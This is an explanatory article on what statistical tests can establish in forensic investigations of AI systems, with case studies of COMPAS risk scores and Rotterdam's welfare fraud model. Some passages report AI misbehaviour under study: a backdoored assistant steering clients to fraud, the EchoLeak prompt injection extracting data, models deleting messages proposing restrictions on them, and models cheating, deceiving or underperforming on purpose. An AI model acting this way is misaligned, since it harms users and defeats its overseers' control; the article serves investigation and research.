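# Statistical tests in forensic investigations of AI systems: what they can and cannot establish

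## What investigators have, and the three questions they ask

AI forensics is the investigation of an AI system after an incident, such as a fatal self-driving car crash or a cyberattack by an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on its own). Investigators try to establish what the system did, what led to it, and who is accountable.

The phrase often refers instead to the use of AI in police work. *Reliability and Admissibility of AI-Generated Forensic Evidence in Criminal Trials* (2026) describes software that sorts through terabytes of emails and chat logs or identifies suspects by voice. According to *Forensic Implications of Localized AI* (2026), research on AI and forensics has mostly treated AI as a tool for investigators and seldom as the subject of investigation.

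Lawmakers have begun to create a demand for such investigations. The EU's AI Act requires a "serious incident" to be reported within two days if it seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, ten days if someone dies, and fifteen days otherwise. California gives developers of the most advanced models fifteen days to report, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares these rules and finds that the analysis of reported incidents is still at an early stage. It distinguishes reconstructing a single incident from looking for patterns across many.

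Most methods in forensic investigations of AI systems are statistical. An investigator counts how often a system misbehaves, compares groups of cases or runs the system many times, and so learns what the system tends to do. But a court, a regulator or a bereaved family usually wants to know about one event. Much of the field's difficulty lies in using evidence about a system's general behavior to answer questions about a single case.

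### How the field began

Baggili and Behzadan (2019), in *Founding The Domain of AI Forensics*, gave the first working definition of AI forensics: the tools, techniques and protocols for collecting, analysing and reporting digital evidence "pertaining to failures in AI-enabled systems". They wrote that an investigation should determine what sequence of events led to the failure, where it took place, whether anyone acted maliciously, who is responsible and whether anyone could have prevented it. They grouped the evidence by whether the fault might lie in the training, the underlying hardware and software, the application around the model, or the model itself.

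Baggili and Behzadan also considered how AI forensics would fare in court. Under the American Daubert process, a judge weighing expert evidence asks whether the method has been tested, has a known error rate, has been published and peer reviewed, and is generally accepted by the relevant scientists. They expected the error rate to be a problem in one situation. An investigator who cannot open a model may build a replica from its answers and study that instead, but there was no sound way to state how inaccurate the replica might be.

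Schneider and Breitinger (2020), in *Towards AI Forensics*, reduced the inquiry to two questions, whether the AI system caused the incident and why. They applied these to a hypothetical case in which an attacker retrains a delivery drone's image recogniser so that the drone drops its parcel on a person. They trained 30 networks without tampering, 30 with the attacker's pictures in place of those that should trigger the drop, and 30 with the attacker's pictures added to the proper ones. Overall error was 44% in every group. On the pictures that should trigger the drop, the error rate was 40% for the untampered networks, 99% for those with replaced pictures, and 42% for those with added pictures. A simple check of error rates on these pictures would therefore detect the replacement but miss the addition.

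In 2026 two groups of researchers proposed process models, which are general schemes for conducting an investigation. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, August 2026) starts from what the investigator can access. *FALC* (Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues, November 2026) starts from the life of the system, which it divides into seven stages, from governance and data acquisition through to use, and it lists the records each stage leaves behind. Staeves and colleagues object to the 2019 definition because it covers only failures. A chatbot that helps a criminal while working as designed has not failed, but its records are still evidence. Dehghantanha and Homayoun's list of possible causes includes a similar case, in which a model works properly and is not attacked but still produces a harmful output.

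The November model also rates each kind of question by whether techniques exist to answer it. Existing techniques can establish which actions an AI system performed, but linking those actions to what a user typed requires new ones. Staeves and colleagues therefore advise investigators to begin with ordinary documents, such as audit results and version histories, and to examine the model itself only as a last resort. Neither scheme has been tested much. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call their workflow "not a validated standard", and Staeves and colleagues tried theirs on one past investigation.

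### What an investigator can hold

Dehghantanha and Homayoun distinguish three levels of access and examine the same invented incident at each level. In the incident, a financial firm uses an AI assistant built on another company's model. Over several weeks, the assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product and eventually triggers an unauthorised transaction.

| Access | What the investigator holds | Who typically has it | Finding in the example |
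|---|---|---|---|
| Black box | Inputs, outputs and their timing | A regulator called in afterwards | The harmful pattern is real, its cause unresolved (low confidence) |
| Grey box | Logs, prompts, settings, reference documents, records of tool use | A firm that deploys someone else's model | The suspect reference document does not reproduce the behaviour alone, and the policy checks ran as configured (medium confidence) |
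| White box | The model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its training data | The developer | The behaviour traces back to poisoned training examples (high confidence) |

The confidence grades reflect the two researchers' judgement about a hypothetical case, not data on how often such findings turn out to be right. Real access is also more uneven than the table shows. An investigator may have the weights without the training data, or the logs without the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model).

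The context window, meaning all the text available to the model when it produced its answer, is usually lost once the request ends unless someone had set up logging beforehand. Weights and training data last, but the developer has them. Dehghantanha and Homayoun conclude that the party first hit by an incident often cannot reach the evidence that would best explain it. A provider may also update the model after the incident. In Dehghantanha and Homayoun's example, a regulator learns that this has happened and can no longer be sure that the model under test is the one that did the harm.

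A log, the record a system keeps of its inputs, outputs, actions and settings, can be detailed and still lack what investigators need. Gruber and Hilgert, in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), examined the traces that OpenClaw, a widely used personal AI assistant, leaves on a computer's disk. OpenClaw keeps a transcript of each session with the messages, the tool calls and their results, and when a user deletes a session, it only renames the file. But it deletes general log files older than 24 hours and never stores the assembled context window. Its transcripts can include the chain of thought, the text a model writes as reasoning before it answers or acts, but the providers of leading models such as Claude and Gemini pass on only a summary. Even the full text would be doubtful evidence of motive, because reasoning models often don't mention the cues that shaped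 their answers.

Providers set their own policies on how long to keep their copies. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) reports that, at the time, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years where it detected a breach of its usage policies. Both Anthropic and OpenAI let approved customers choose no retention at all. The paper uses EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let a malicious email extract confidential data, to show what an outsider misses. Copilot may have failed to tell the hidden commands from the user's requests, or it may have told them apart and complied anyway. The public advisories don't settle which, and finding out would require the activity logs and reasoning traces, which Microsoft did not publish.

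An investigator with full access to the weights and training data can look for the training examples that most influenced an output, compare the weights with those of a known clean copy, or inspect the activations, the values inside the network as it runs. Even then, Dehghantanha and Homayoun regard the results as "forensic indicators rather than automatic proof of causality", because in large models such techniques are often approximate, sensitive to assumptions and hard for anyone else to reproduce. Staeves and colleagues are more critical of explanation methods, which include feature attribution (dividing a model's output for one case among its inputs). Researchers have not yet evaluated these methods for forensic use, most of them need input data that an investigator may not have, and their results come with "unquantified uncertainty". That makes them difficult to defend in court, where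 a judge applying Daubert can ask about error rates.

Some recent experiments support the caution. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) studied a web agent that sometimes tried to act on page elements that did not exist. A probe, a small classifier trained on the model's activations, could predict these errors, but it stopped working when the researchers changed only the format in which the agent wrote its actions. In a test reported on its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic had AI predictors judge whether a given edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Predictors that could read the model's activations through one of several tools did no better than one that was given only the transcript.

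### One set of counts, three questions

Whatever access investigators have, they can ask what occurred together, what happens when someone changes something, or what would have happened in one particular case if something had been different. The answers can differ widely, as an invented example shows.

A company reviews its chatbot's conversations and finds harmful replies in 80 of 1,000 conversations with a search tool switched on, and in 20 of 1,000 with it off. This is an association, meaning that two things occur together more often than expected by chance. To test for one, the analyst assumes there is no effect or relation (the null hypothesis) and computes a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if that assumption is true. Here the p-value is about one in a billion. The harm rate is 6 percentage points higher with the tool on, and a 95% confidence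 interval gives a range for this difference of about 4 to 8 points. Over repeated samples, 95% of intervals computed this way contain the true value.

So chance doesn't explain the gap, and the company might well remove the tool. Before it does, someone sorts the conversations by topic. Medication, a risky subject, comes up in 800 of the conversations with the tool on, but in only 200 of those with it off. Of the conversations about medication, 10% go wrong whether the tool is on or off, and none of the others do.

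| | Tool on | Tool off |
|---|---|---|
| Risky topic | 80 harmful of 800 (10%) | 20 harmful of 200 (10%) |
| Other topics | 0 harmful of 200 | 0 harmful of 800 |
| All conversations | 80 harmful of 1,000 (8%) | 20 harmful of 1,000 (2%) |

Within each topic, the tool makes no difference. The topic is a confounder, a third factor that influences both the supposed cause and the outcome. People who ask about medication switch the tool on more often, and their conversations go wrong more often. The tiny p-value was correct, but it ruled out only chance, not confounding by topic.

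With two factors a table is enough. With twenty, analysts use regression, which fits an equation to the data and gives each factor a coefficient, the difference in the outcome that goes with that factor when the others stay the same. In this example the equation would be

harm rate = a + b × (tool on) + c × (risky topic).

If the analyst leaves the topic out, b is 0.06, the same 6 points as in the raw comparison. Including the topic reduces b to 0 and gives a c of 0.10. A regression can adjust only for recorded factors, so if the logs had not included topics, the analyst would have been left with the coefficient of 0.06 and its p-value.

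The example assumes that the true rate is 10% either way, but an investigator with only the counts could not be so sure, because 20 harmful replies among 200 is a small number. The 95% interval for the difference within the risky topic runs from about 5 percentage points below zero to 5 above. The counts are not evidence that the tool does harm, but they cannot rule out a moderate effect in either direction.

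Schneider and Breitinger's drone study contains an early significance test in AI forensics, but the result is hard to apply to a single drone. To expose the careful tampering, they showed the networks batches of pictures and recorded where the parcel drop ranked among the 97 available categories. The median rank was 2 for pictures like the proper triggers, 4 for pictures like the attacker's and 12 for unrelated ones. A t-test, which compares averages, gave a p-value below 0.0001. But the ranks varied widely, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of about 9 for pictures like the attacker's and 23 for unrelated ones. The test concerns the average over 30 networks trained for the purpose. An investigator who has seized one drone has only one network, and because ranks vary so much, a single rank of 4 would be weak evidence.

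#### Changing something on purpose

The company could settle the question about the tool with an intervention, which means deliberately changing one thing and observing whether the outcome changes. If it switches the tool on or off at random for each new conversation, the two groups will contain roughly the same mix of topics. Half of the 2,000 conversations were about medication, so the company should expect about 50 harmful replies per 1,000 in both groups.

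That forecast assumes that people choose the topic first. Suppose instead that having the tool leads users to ask it medication questions they would otherwise have taken elsewhere. The topic is then a step on the path from the tool to the harm, and the random trial will again give something like 80 against 20. The table would look the same in either case, so investigators can't tell from it whether adjusting for the topic removes a false effect or hides a real one.

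AI systems are well suited to interventions because an investigator with access can run them repeatedly. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, varies features of a model's environment and measures how the rate of unsanctioned behaviour changes. One such behaviour is deleting messages that propose restrictions on the AI. If clearer instructions stop the deletions, ambiguous instructions are a reasonable explanation for them. If deletions become more frequent when the model's assigned goal conflicts with what its operators want, misalignment (aims other than those its developers intended) becomes more plausible. Anthropic's CHIVE system automates this type of search by sampling 30 responses to each prompt and looking for prompt edits that change the behaviour.

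Observation alone leaves such explanations open. *Model Incrimination*, a 2026 paper on how to tell whether malign intent underlies a worrying action, points out that the same action can come from confusion. In the related post *Why Did My Model Do That?*, researchers who had studied models that cheated, deceived or deliberately underperformed report that careful changes to the prompt or the environment were by far their best way to check a hypothesis. They caution that it is hard to know what an edit changes. For example, a sentence added to clarify an instruction may also make the prompt look more like a test, so if bad behaviour then drops, either effect could be the cause.

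Researchers in this area often call an edited prompt a "counterfactual". When they compare rates over many runs, they measure the effect of an intervention, which is a fact about the system's tendencies.

#### The one case

A counterfactual, in the strict sense, is about what would have happened in a single case if one thing had been different. Suppose one of the 80 people who received a harmful reply with the tool enabled sues the company, and the court asks whether the reply would have been harmless without the tool.

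Even a perfect experiment may not show whether the tool caused a particular harm. If those 800 conversations about medication were rerun with the tool off and again produced 80 harmful replies, they could be the same 80, in which case the tool had no part in any of them. Or the tool's search results could cause harmful replies in some conversations and prevent them in an equal number, so that a different 80 people would receive harmful replies with the tool off. In that case, each of the original 80 was harmed because the tool was on. Either way, the expected rate of harmful replies is 10% with the tool and 10% without it, in every trial the company could run. The probability of necessity, the chance that a given harm would not have happened without the tool, could therefore be anywhere from 0 to 1.

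An investigator could examine the case directly by replay, running the system again from a recorded point with the tool off. But many AI systems behave differently from one run to the next even when nobody changes anything. Gruber and Hilgert gave OpenClaw identical requests under fixed conditions and got different traces. When asked for a reminder, it sometimes created a scheduled job and sometimes edited a file of periodic tasks. They attribute the variation to random sampling in the model, small differences in the context the program assembles, and outside services whose responses change over time. They conclude that even complete inputs "cannot guarantee a unique explanation for the agent's behavior". A harmless reply on replay might therefore have nothing to do with the missing tool.

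*Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) accounts for chance by describing an agent and its environment with a structural causal model, a set of equations in which each variable depends on certain others plus a noise term that stands for everything random. To work out what would have followed from a different prompt, investigators keep the noise from the original run, change the prompt and work through the equations again. Any difference in the result is due to the prompt, provided that the equations are right and the noise can be recovered. The random draws behind a model's choice of words can in principle be recorded, but investigators have to guess how a live website or another person would have responded.

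*Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* gives reasons to doubt that comparing matched pairs of valid and mistaken actions can yet work for agents in realistic settings. In its case study, the valid and mistaken actions came from different pages, tasks and points in a run, so the researchers had no matched pairs to compare. Existing methods for building such pairs assume a known set of possible states and runs that resemble one another, and neither assumption holds for an agent on the open web.

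## Court risk scores judged from their outputs: COMPAS in Broward County

COMPAS is a commercial program that scores people's risk of committing another crime, and American judges, prisons and parole boards consult its scores. The developer, Northpointe, keeps the formula secret. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica investigated whether the scores were biased against Black defendants, but it had only black-box access. It could see the scores and look up the criminal records of the people scored. Researchers still disagree about what those data show.

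ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes a dataset built from scores that reporters obtained through a public records request. The scores covered all 18,610 people whom Broward County, Florida, assessed in 2013 and 2014. The reporters kept the 11,757 people who were assessed before trial, because the county mainly uses COMPAS to decide whether to detain defendants before trial. They downloaded about 80,000 criminal records and matched them to the scores by name and date of birth. When they checked a random sample of 400 cases, 3.75% of the matches were wrong. Errors at that rate have little effect on a percentage based on thousands of people, but each wrong match links a defendant to someone else's record.

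COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and Northpointe labels 1 to 4 low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. ProPublica combined medium and high into one "higher risk" group. It counted people as reoffenders if police arrested and jailed them for a new offence within two years. For 7,214 defendants it had enough records to compare the score with the outcome, and most of them were Black or white:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
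|---|---|---|
| Higher risk, rearrested | 1,369 | 505 |
| Higher risk, not rearrested | 805 | 349 |
| Low risk, rearrested | 532 | 461 |
| Low risk, not rearrested | 990 | 1,139 |

The false positive rate is the share of people with no new arrest whom COMPAS had rated higher risk. It was 45% for Black defendants (805 of 1,795) and 23% for white defendants (349 of 1,488). The false negative rate, the share of rearrested people whom COMPAS had rated low risk, was 28% for Black defendants and 48% for white defendants. The errors therefore tended to count against Black defendants and in favour of white ones.

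### Two measures of fairness that conflict

Northpointe replied that the scores were fair by another measure. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the company argued that similar proportions of the Black and white defendants labelled high-risk reoffended. ProPublica's own counts support this. Among those rated higher risk, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants were rearrested. Statisticians call this share the positive predictive value.

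In *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* (2016), the criminologists Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp also rejected ProPublica's conclusion. They objected that Northpointe had designed the recidivism scales for people on probation or parole, and that ProPublica had collapsed three risk levels into two. Their main objection was about the meaning of bias. Under the professional standards for educational and psychological tests, a test is biased if the same score predicts different outcomes for different groups, and a difference in average scores is not enough to show this.

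Researchers call this kind of comparison an outcome test. If COMPAS exaggerated the risk posed by Black defendants, they should be rearrested less often than white defendants with the same rating. Flores and colleagues looked at 5,278 Black and white defendants and found that Black defendants were rearrested slightly more often at each risk level. Police rearrested 35% of Black defendants and 29% of white defendants rated low risk, 56% and 53% of those rated medium risk, and 75% and 73% of those rated high risk.

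Flores and colleagues also disputed ProPublica's use of a p-value. In a model of the time until rearrest, ProPublica found that high-risk white defendants were 3.61 times as likely to reoffend as low-risk white defendants, while the ratio for Black defendants was 2.99. The p-value for the difference was 0.0574, and ProPublica concluded that the score worked differently for the two groups. Flores and colleagues replied that a threshold of 0.001 would be more suitable, because with over 10,000 defendants even trivial differences can reach statistical significance. They also argued that the size of a difference matters more than its p-value.

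The number of records can also overstate the sample size. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) uses 60,789 COMPAS records, a third of which are scores for general recidivism. Broward County gave each pretrial defendant at least three scores, so the records probably represent about 20,000 assessments. A test that treated every record as a separate person would produce p-values that were too small.

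ProPublica and its critics were both right about the numbers. Soon after the story appeared, the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova and, separately, the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved that the two standards of fairness conflict. When one group has a higher base rate (the share who are rearrested) and prediction is imperfect, a score with the same predictive value in both groups cannot also have the same false positive and false negative rates. Chouldechova's version follows from the definitions:

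false positive rate = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − false negative rate),

where p is the base rate and PPV the positive predictive value.

A tool can be equally reliable in two groups by two measures and still have different false positive rates if the groups' rearrest rates differ. In a hypothetical example, each group has 1,000 people, of whom 500 are rearrested in the first group and 250 in the second. In both groups, the tool flags 60% of the people who are later rearrested, and 60% of the people it flags are rearrested. It flags 500 people in the first group, 300 correctly and 200 wrongly, and 250 in the second, 150 correctly and 100 wrongly. The false positive rate, which is the share of people not rearrested who were flagged, is 40% in the first group (200 of 500), about three times the 13% in the second (100 of 750).

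The same formula gives a rough estimate of how much of the Broward gap in false positive rates comes from base rates. In ProPublica's table, police rearrested 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants. If COMPAS had had the same predictive value and false negative rate for white defendants as for Black defendants, the white false positive rate would have been 27%. The actual rates were 23% for white defendants and 45% for Black defendants, so most of the gap (18 of 22 percentage points) would have appeared even if the score had matched on both measures. An investigator can't infer from the gap alone that COMPAS treats defendants differently by race.

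Equal predictive value does not prove fairness either, because all these tables count arrests, which depend on police activity as well as on what people do. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) illustrates a related problem with two invented groups in which 3% of people are violent. A hypothetical tool uses ten yes-or-no risk factors, which are more common among nonviolent people in the more heavily policed group. Its high-risk flag is right more than half the time in the less policed group and 11% of the time in the other. In ProPublica's data on real defendants, only 20% of those whom COMPAS rated medium or high risk for violence were arrested for a violent crime within two years.

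*Fairness Is More Than Algorithms* (2025) uses the Broward records to separate the score from what happens after it. It compares how soon police rearrest Black and white defendants with the same risk rating. A racial gap between such defendants would point to influences beyond the score. The coefficient in ProPublica's earlier model of time until rearrest implies that, among defendants rated low risk, the rate of rearrest at any given time was about 32% higher for Black defendants than for white defendants. This gap could reflect differences in policing, in people's circumstances, or in risk within the broad "low" category, and arrest dates alone cannot separate these explanations.

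### What the race coefficient can show

ProPublica also ran a regression and made a stronger claim about the result. In its main story, it wrote that the test "isolated the effect of race" from criminal history, later offending, age and gender, and that Black defendants were still 45% more likely to be rated higher risk.

The regression covered 6,172 defendants. Because the outcome was a yes or no (higher risk or low risk), ProPublica used logistic regression, which models the odds: the probability of a higher-risk rating divided by the probability of a low-risk one. The coefficients add up to the natural logarithm of the odds. Leaving aside the other racial categories, the fitted equation was

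log odds = −1.526 + 0.477 × (Black) + 1.308 × (under 25) − 1.356 × (over 45) + 0.269 × (number of prior offences) + 0.221 × (female) − 0.311 × (misdemeanour charge) + 0.686 × (rearrested within two years).

Raising e (about 2.718) to the power of a coefficient gives an odds ratio. For race, e^0.477 is 1.61, so a Black defendant's odds of a higher-risk rating were 1.61 times those of a white defendant with the same values for everything else in the equation. The standard error of 0.069 gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1.41 to 1.84 for this ratio, so chance is a poor explanation for the difference.

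The odds ratio of 1.61 is the same for everyone in this model, but it does not mean that a higher rating is 61% more likely, because the change in probability depends on the defendant's other characteristics. For a white man aged 25 to 45 with no prior offences, a felony charge and no later arrest, the odds of a higher rating are e^−1.526, or 0.22, which is a probability of 18%. For a Black man with the same characteristics, the odds are 0.35 and the probability is 26%. The second probability is about 1.45 times the first, which is the 45% in the story. For men under 25 with ten prior offences, the same equation gives probabilities of 92% and 95%, so the Black defendant is only 3% more likely to receive the higher rating.

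Northpointe objected that the regression was backwards because it used later arrests to predict an earlier score. ProPublica replied in its *Technical Response to Northpointe* that it was testing whether race was related to the score after accounting for the other factors, not trying to predict reoffending. That is a reasonable use of a regression. But like the error rates, it compares people with the same later outcome, so a difference in underlying risk that the other variables don't capture can again appear as an effect of race.

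A more basic difficulty is that COMPAS draws on 137 variables, most of which ProPublica did not have. As with the missing topic in the chatbot example, part of the effect of an omitted answer can end up in the race coefficient. In a linear regression the arithmetic is simple:

apparent effect of race = direct effect of race + (effect of the omitted answer) × (difference between the groups in how often people give it).

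Suppose a secret formula doesn't use race but adds 2 points for anyone who reports difficulty finding a well-paid job. If 50% of Black defendants and 30% of otherwise similar white defendants report this, a regression that leaves out that answer will show a race effect of 0.4 points (2 × 0.2). COMPAS includes a question about finding a job above minimum wage. A formula like this could still be unfair, because the job question is partly a stand-in for race. But the unfairness would come from the choice of questions, and the regression could not identify which question was responsible.

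#### Reconstructing the effect of age

Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, tried to work out part of the formula. Northpointe's documentation describes the raw score as a weighted sum of current age, age at first arrest and several subscales built from the questionnaire, such as criminal involvement and substance abuse. Only the two ages can lower the raw score, which the program later converts to the 1-to-10 scale.

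They reasoned that the lowest possible score at any age should belong to someone with no earlier arrests whose answers added nothing on any subscale. If the data contain at least one such person at most ages, the bottom edge of a plot of raw scores against age shows the contribution of age alone. This works even though most of the questionnaire answers are missing, because these people's missing answers add nothing to their scores.

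That edge was curved, although according to the documentation it should be a straight line. Using 100 people with no known criminal history, Rudin and colleagues estimated that each extra year of age lowered the general recidivism score by 0.056 up to age 33, by 0.032 between 33 and 50, and by 0.021 after that. The violent recidivism score fell more steeply among the young, by 0.205 a year up to about age 22.

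They then subtracted the age curve from everyone's general score and tried to predict the remainder from criminal history, with and without race. Adding race made little difference. With boosted decision trees, a flexible machine-learning method, it reduced the typical error from 0.520 to 0.506. An ordinary regression like ProPublica's had produced a large and significant race coefficient on almost the same data. Rudin and colleagues concluded that COMPAS has "at most weak dependence on race" after accounting for age and criminal history.

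Rudin and colleagues' evidence for a curved age effect is stronger than their evidence about race. Including race improved accuracy only slightly, but by a rough calculation, an average gap of about a quarter of a raw point between two equal-sized groups would be enough to produce that gain. On the reconstructed curve, a gap that size equals the effect of about four years of age for a young defendant. Criminal history also explained surprisingly little of the score left after subtracting the age effect, and the researchers had none of the 22 questionnaire items behind the employment, education and substance abuse subscales. They acknowledge that only Northpointe could check their assumptions.

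Rudin and colleagues also criticise ProPublica for assuming that age has a linear effect, but the published regression sorted defendants into three age bands. The bands create a related problem, because the regression treats everyone in a band as the same age. The median age at assessment was 27 for Black defendants and 33 for white defendants, both within the 25-to-45 band. Rudin and colleagues estimate that this six-year difference changes the raw score by about a third of a point. If Black defendants within the band were younger on average than white defendants, some of the effect of youth would have shown up as an effect of race.

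Rudin and colleagues also tested a rule that anyone can inspect, which predicts a new arrest if the defendant is 24 or younger and no arrest otherwise. Its false positive rate was about 10 percentage points higher for Black defendants, and its false negative rate was about 10 points higher for white defendants. These gaps are roughly half as large as those for COMPAS, but they come from a rule that uses only age. People can debate whether this rule is fair without first having to argue about what the rule is, as they must with COMPAS.

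### Two people and their scores

Eric Loomis challenged the use of COMPAS in his own sentencing. Wisconsin prosecutors had accused him of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied this and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The judge mentioned the rating when he ruled out probation, and sentenced Loomis to a total of six years of confinement and five years of supervision (Bradley 2016, *State v. Eric L. Loomis*). Loomis argued that he could not check the score's accuracy because its formula was secret, and that a prediction drawn from group data denied him an individualized sentence.

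The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence in *State v. Loomis* (2016). Justice Bradley, writing for the majority, accepted that the scores can identify groups of high-risk offenders but "not a particular high-risk individual". She allowed judges to consider them as long as they did not treat a score as decisive and received written warnings about its limits. She noted that Loomis could check the 21 questions and answers in his report, including one that recorded 12 previous arrests. He could therefore look for false answers, but without the weights he could not tell which answers had raised his score. In a separate opinion, Justice Shirley Abrahamson complained that the court had repeatedly asked both sides how COMPAS works and received few answers, although her colleagues had refused Northpointe's request to file a brief.

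Whether the score had changed the sentence was a separate question. At a later hearing, the judge who imposed the sentence said he would have given exactly the same one if the report had never mentioned COMPAS, and the Supreme Court relied on this. He was the person best placed to know, but his decision was being challenged, and no experiment could check his claim.

Washington Monthly's *Code of Silence* (2017) reports that a New York parole board refused to release Glenn Rodríguez in July 2016, after he had served 26 years for his part in a fatal robbery at sixteen. He had gone a decade without a disciplinary infraction, but the board cited his high COMPAS score for prison misconduct, a separate scale from the recidivism scores in ProPublica's study. The problem was Question 19 on the form, which asked whether he appeared to have "notable disciplinary issues". The evaluator had ticked yes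 when he should have ticked no.

Rodríguez compared his form with those of other inmates and found one whose answers matched his own except on question 19. Another inmate obtained a reassessment in which only that answer changed, from yes to no, and that inmate's score fell from 8 to 1. A prison official agreed in writing that Rodríguez's answer should change, but nobody recalculated his score. Washington Monthly credits him with showing that the error mattered, while Rudin and colleagues write that he could not demonstrate its effect on his score. He had strong evidence that the answer could have a large effect, but without a recalculation he could not confirm how much it affected his own score.

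A regression over thousands of other inmates' scores could not have filled that gap. Inmates with a "yes" on question 19 probably have worse disciplinary records than those with a "no", and COMPAS also counts the official record. The coefficient for question 19 would therefore include some of the record's effect unless the researcher could adjust for it fully. Few people in the data would resemble Rodríguez, because his answer contradicted his record.

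Even if the researcher isolated the average effect of a "yes", the effect on Rodríguez's score could be different. A formula can give the same answer more weight when it is combined with certain other answers. COMPAS also converts raw scores to a 1-to-10 scale by comparing them with scores from a local population, so the same reduction in raw score might move one inmate down several steps and leave another on the same step.

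The other inmate's reassessment is better evidence because it changed only one answer. If the misconduct scale is a simple weighted sum, as the documentation describes for the recidivism scales, correcting question 19 would have lowered Rodríguez's raw score by the same amount as the other inmate's. He would still have needed his raw score and the boundaries between the steps to know his new place on the 1-to-10 scale. Northpointe did not disclose the formula or the weights.

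Yet the calculation he needed was simple. COMPAS scores contain no random element, so entering his questionnaire again with the one answer corrected would have shown exactly how that answer affected his score. A single rerun would have been enough, whereas an investigator needs repeated runs for an AI agent that behaves differently each time.

A corrected score would not have shown whether the error caused the board to deny Rodríguez parole in July. When he went before the board again in January 2017, his misconduct score was still high, and this time the board released him. A high score evidently did not make denial inevitable, but it may still have changed the outcome of the first hearing.

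## A welfare fraud score examined with the model in hand: Rotterdam

From 2017 the Dutch city of Rotterdam used a machine-learning model to help choose which welfare recipients to investigate for fraud. In March 2023 the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the magazine WIRED published an analysis of it. Their reporters had the model itself and could score anyone, real or hypothetical, whereas ProPublica's reporters had only the scores that COMPAS produced.

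Getting that far took the reporters almost two years. They sent more than 100 freedom of information requests across a dozen countries, and only Rotterdam, of the dozens of cities they contacted, would share its code, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023). The city released the model file later, when it faced possible court action. It refused to release the training data on privacy grounds and sent charts of each variable instead. The web page containing the charts also held real rows of the training data, without names, phone numbers or postcodes, according to *Suspicion Machines Methodology* by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues. The city said this "should not have happened" and asked the reporters to delete the data, which they decided to do only after publication.

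Such access is rare. *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* (Feathers, 2023) contrasts Rotterdam with Michigan, where the MiDAS program wrongly denied unemployment benefits to tens of thousands of people. Ten years after its launch, a lawyer for some of those people still did not know whether he had seen the actual algorithm.

Rotterdam built its model with the consultancy Accenture. It is a gradient boosting machine made up of 500 decision trees. Each tree assigns a person a value based on the answers to up to nine questions, such as whether they are female. Each new tree is trained to correct the errors left by earlier trees, and the program combines all 500 values into a risk score between 0 and 1. The model had 315 inputs, including age, gender, neighbourhood, the length of the person's last relationship and caseworkers' comments on their appearance.

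Officials ranked the city's roughly 30,000 recipients by score and referred those in the top 10% for investigation. They typically investigated 1,000 to 1,500 people a year on this basis, and might not pick the same person two years in a row. Some investigations were checks of bank statements, while others were home visits in which officials reportedly searched through laundry and counted toothbrushes. Some people lost part or all of their benefits over small errors.

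The city's evaluation found the model 50% more accurate than picking people at random. Random checks found a violation in about 21% of cases. If "more accurate" means more violations per investigation, about 32% of the model's selections would have revealed a violation, and most of the people it selected would have done nothing wrong. Rotterdam put the model on hold in 2021, well before the reporters published. The Municipality of Rotterdam's *Reexamining benefit recipients*, an entry in the Dutch government's register of algorithms, gives February 2022 as the end date.

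### Changing one detail about everyone

Braun and colleagues compared groups in two ways. First they took the people in the training data as they were and asked whether, for example, women and men were equally likely to score above the high-risk threshold, which they set at the score that 10% of the training data exceeded. This standard is called statistical parity:

P(high risk | woman) = P(high risk | man).

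If women fare worse in the comparison, the cause could be their gender or something correlated with it, such as age. So the reporters also made two copies of the training data, which held about 12,700 people, judging by their figures. They set everyone's gender to male in one copy and female in the other, and left all other inputs unchanged. Scoring both copies gave each person one score as a man and one as a woman.

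| Characteristic | Actual people compared | Same people with this characteristic changed |
|---|---|---|
| Being a parent | Almost 1.7 times the average rate of high-risk scores | 1.09 times the average rate, with one child |
| Not having passed the Dutch language requirement | Almost twice the rate for people who had passed | More than 1.5 times the rate for people who passed 720 days ago |
| Being a woman | Average score 0.01 higher than men's | Average score almost 0.02 higher |

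Confounding exaggerated the effect of parenthood and partly hid the effect of gender. Parents scored high mostly because of other characteristics that go with parenthood, such as having been in a relationship. The reporters also repeated the tests on a synthetic population generated to resemble the training data. In that population, men were slightly more likely than women to receive a high-risk score, yet changing only the gender still raised the scores of women. An investigator with only the population's original scores might have concluded that the model slightly favoured women.

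Age had the largest effect of any single input. When the reporters changed everyone's age in ten-year steps, the average score ranged from 0.45 for the oldest to 0.559 for the youngest. Changing several inputs together had a larger effect. When they set every input about language skills to indicate poor Dutch, a high-risk score was 2.22 times as likely as when they set those inputs to indicate good Dutch. When the inputs described everyone as a migrant mother with financial problems, more than 26% of the dataset scored above the threshold, over five times the share when they described everyone as a single Dutch man.

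The reporters checked the differences with paired t-tests. These add little, because the reporters could compute exactly how this model scores these people. Also, as in the COMPAS dispute, a sample this large can make even a trivial difference statistically significant. The effect of gender, almost 0.02, is small compared with that of age.

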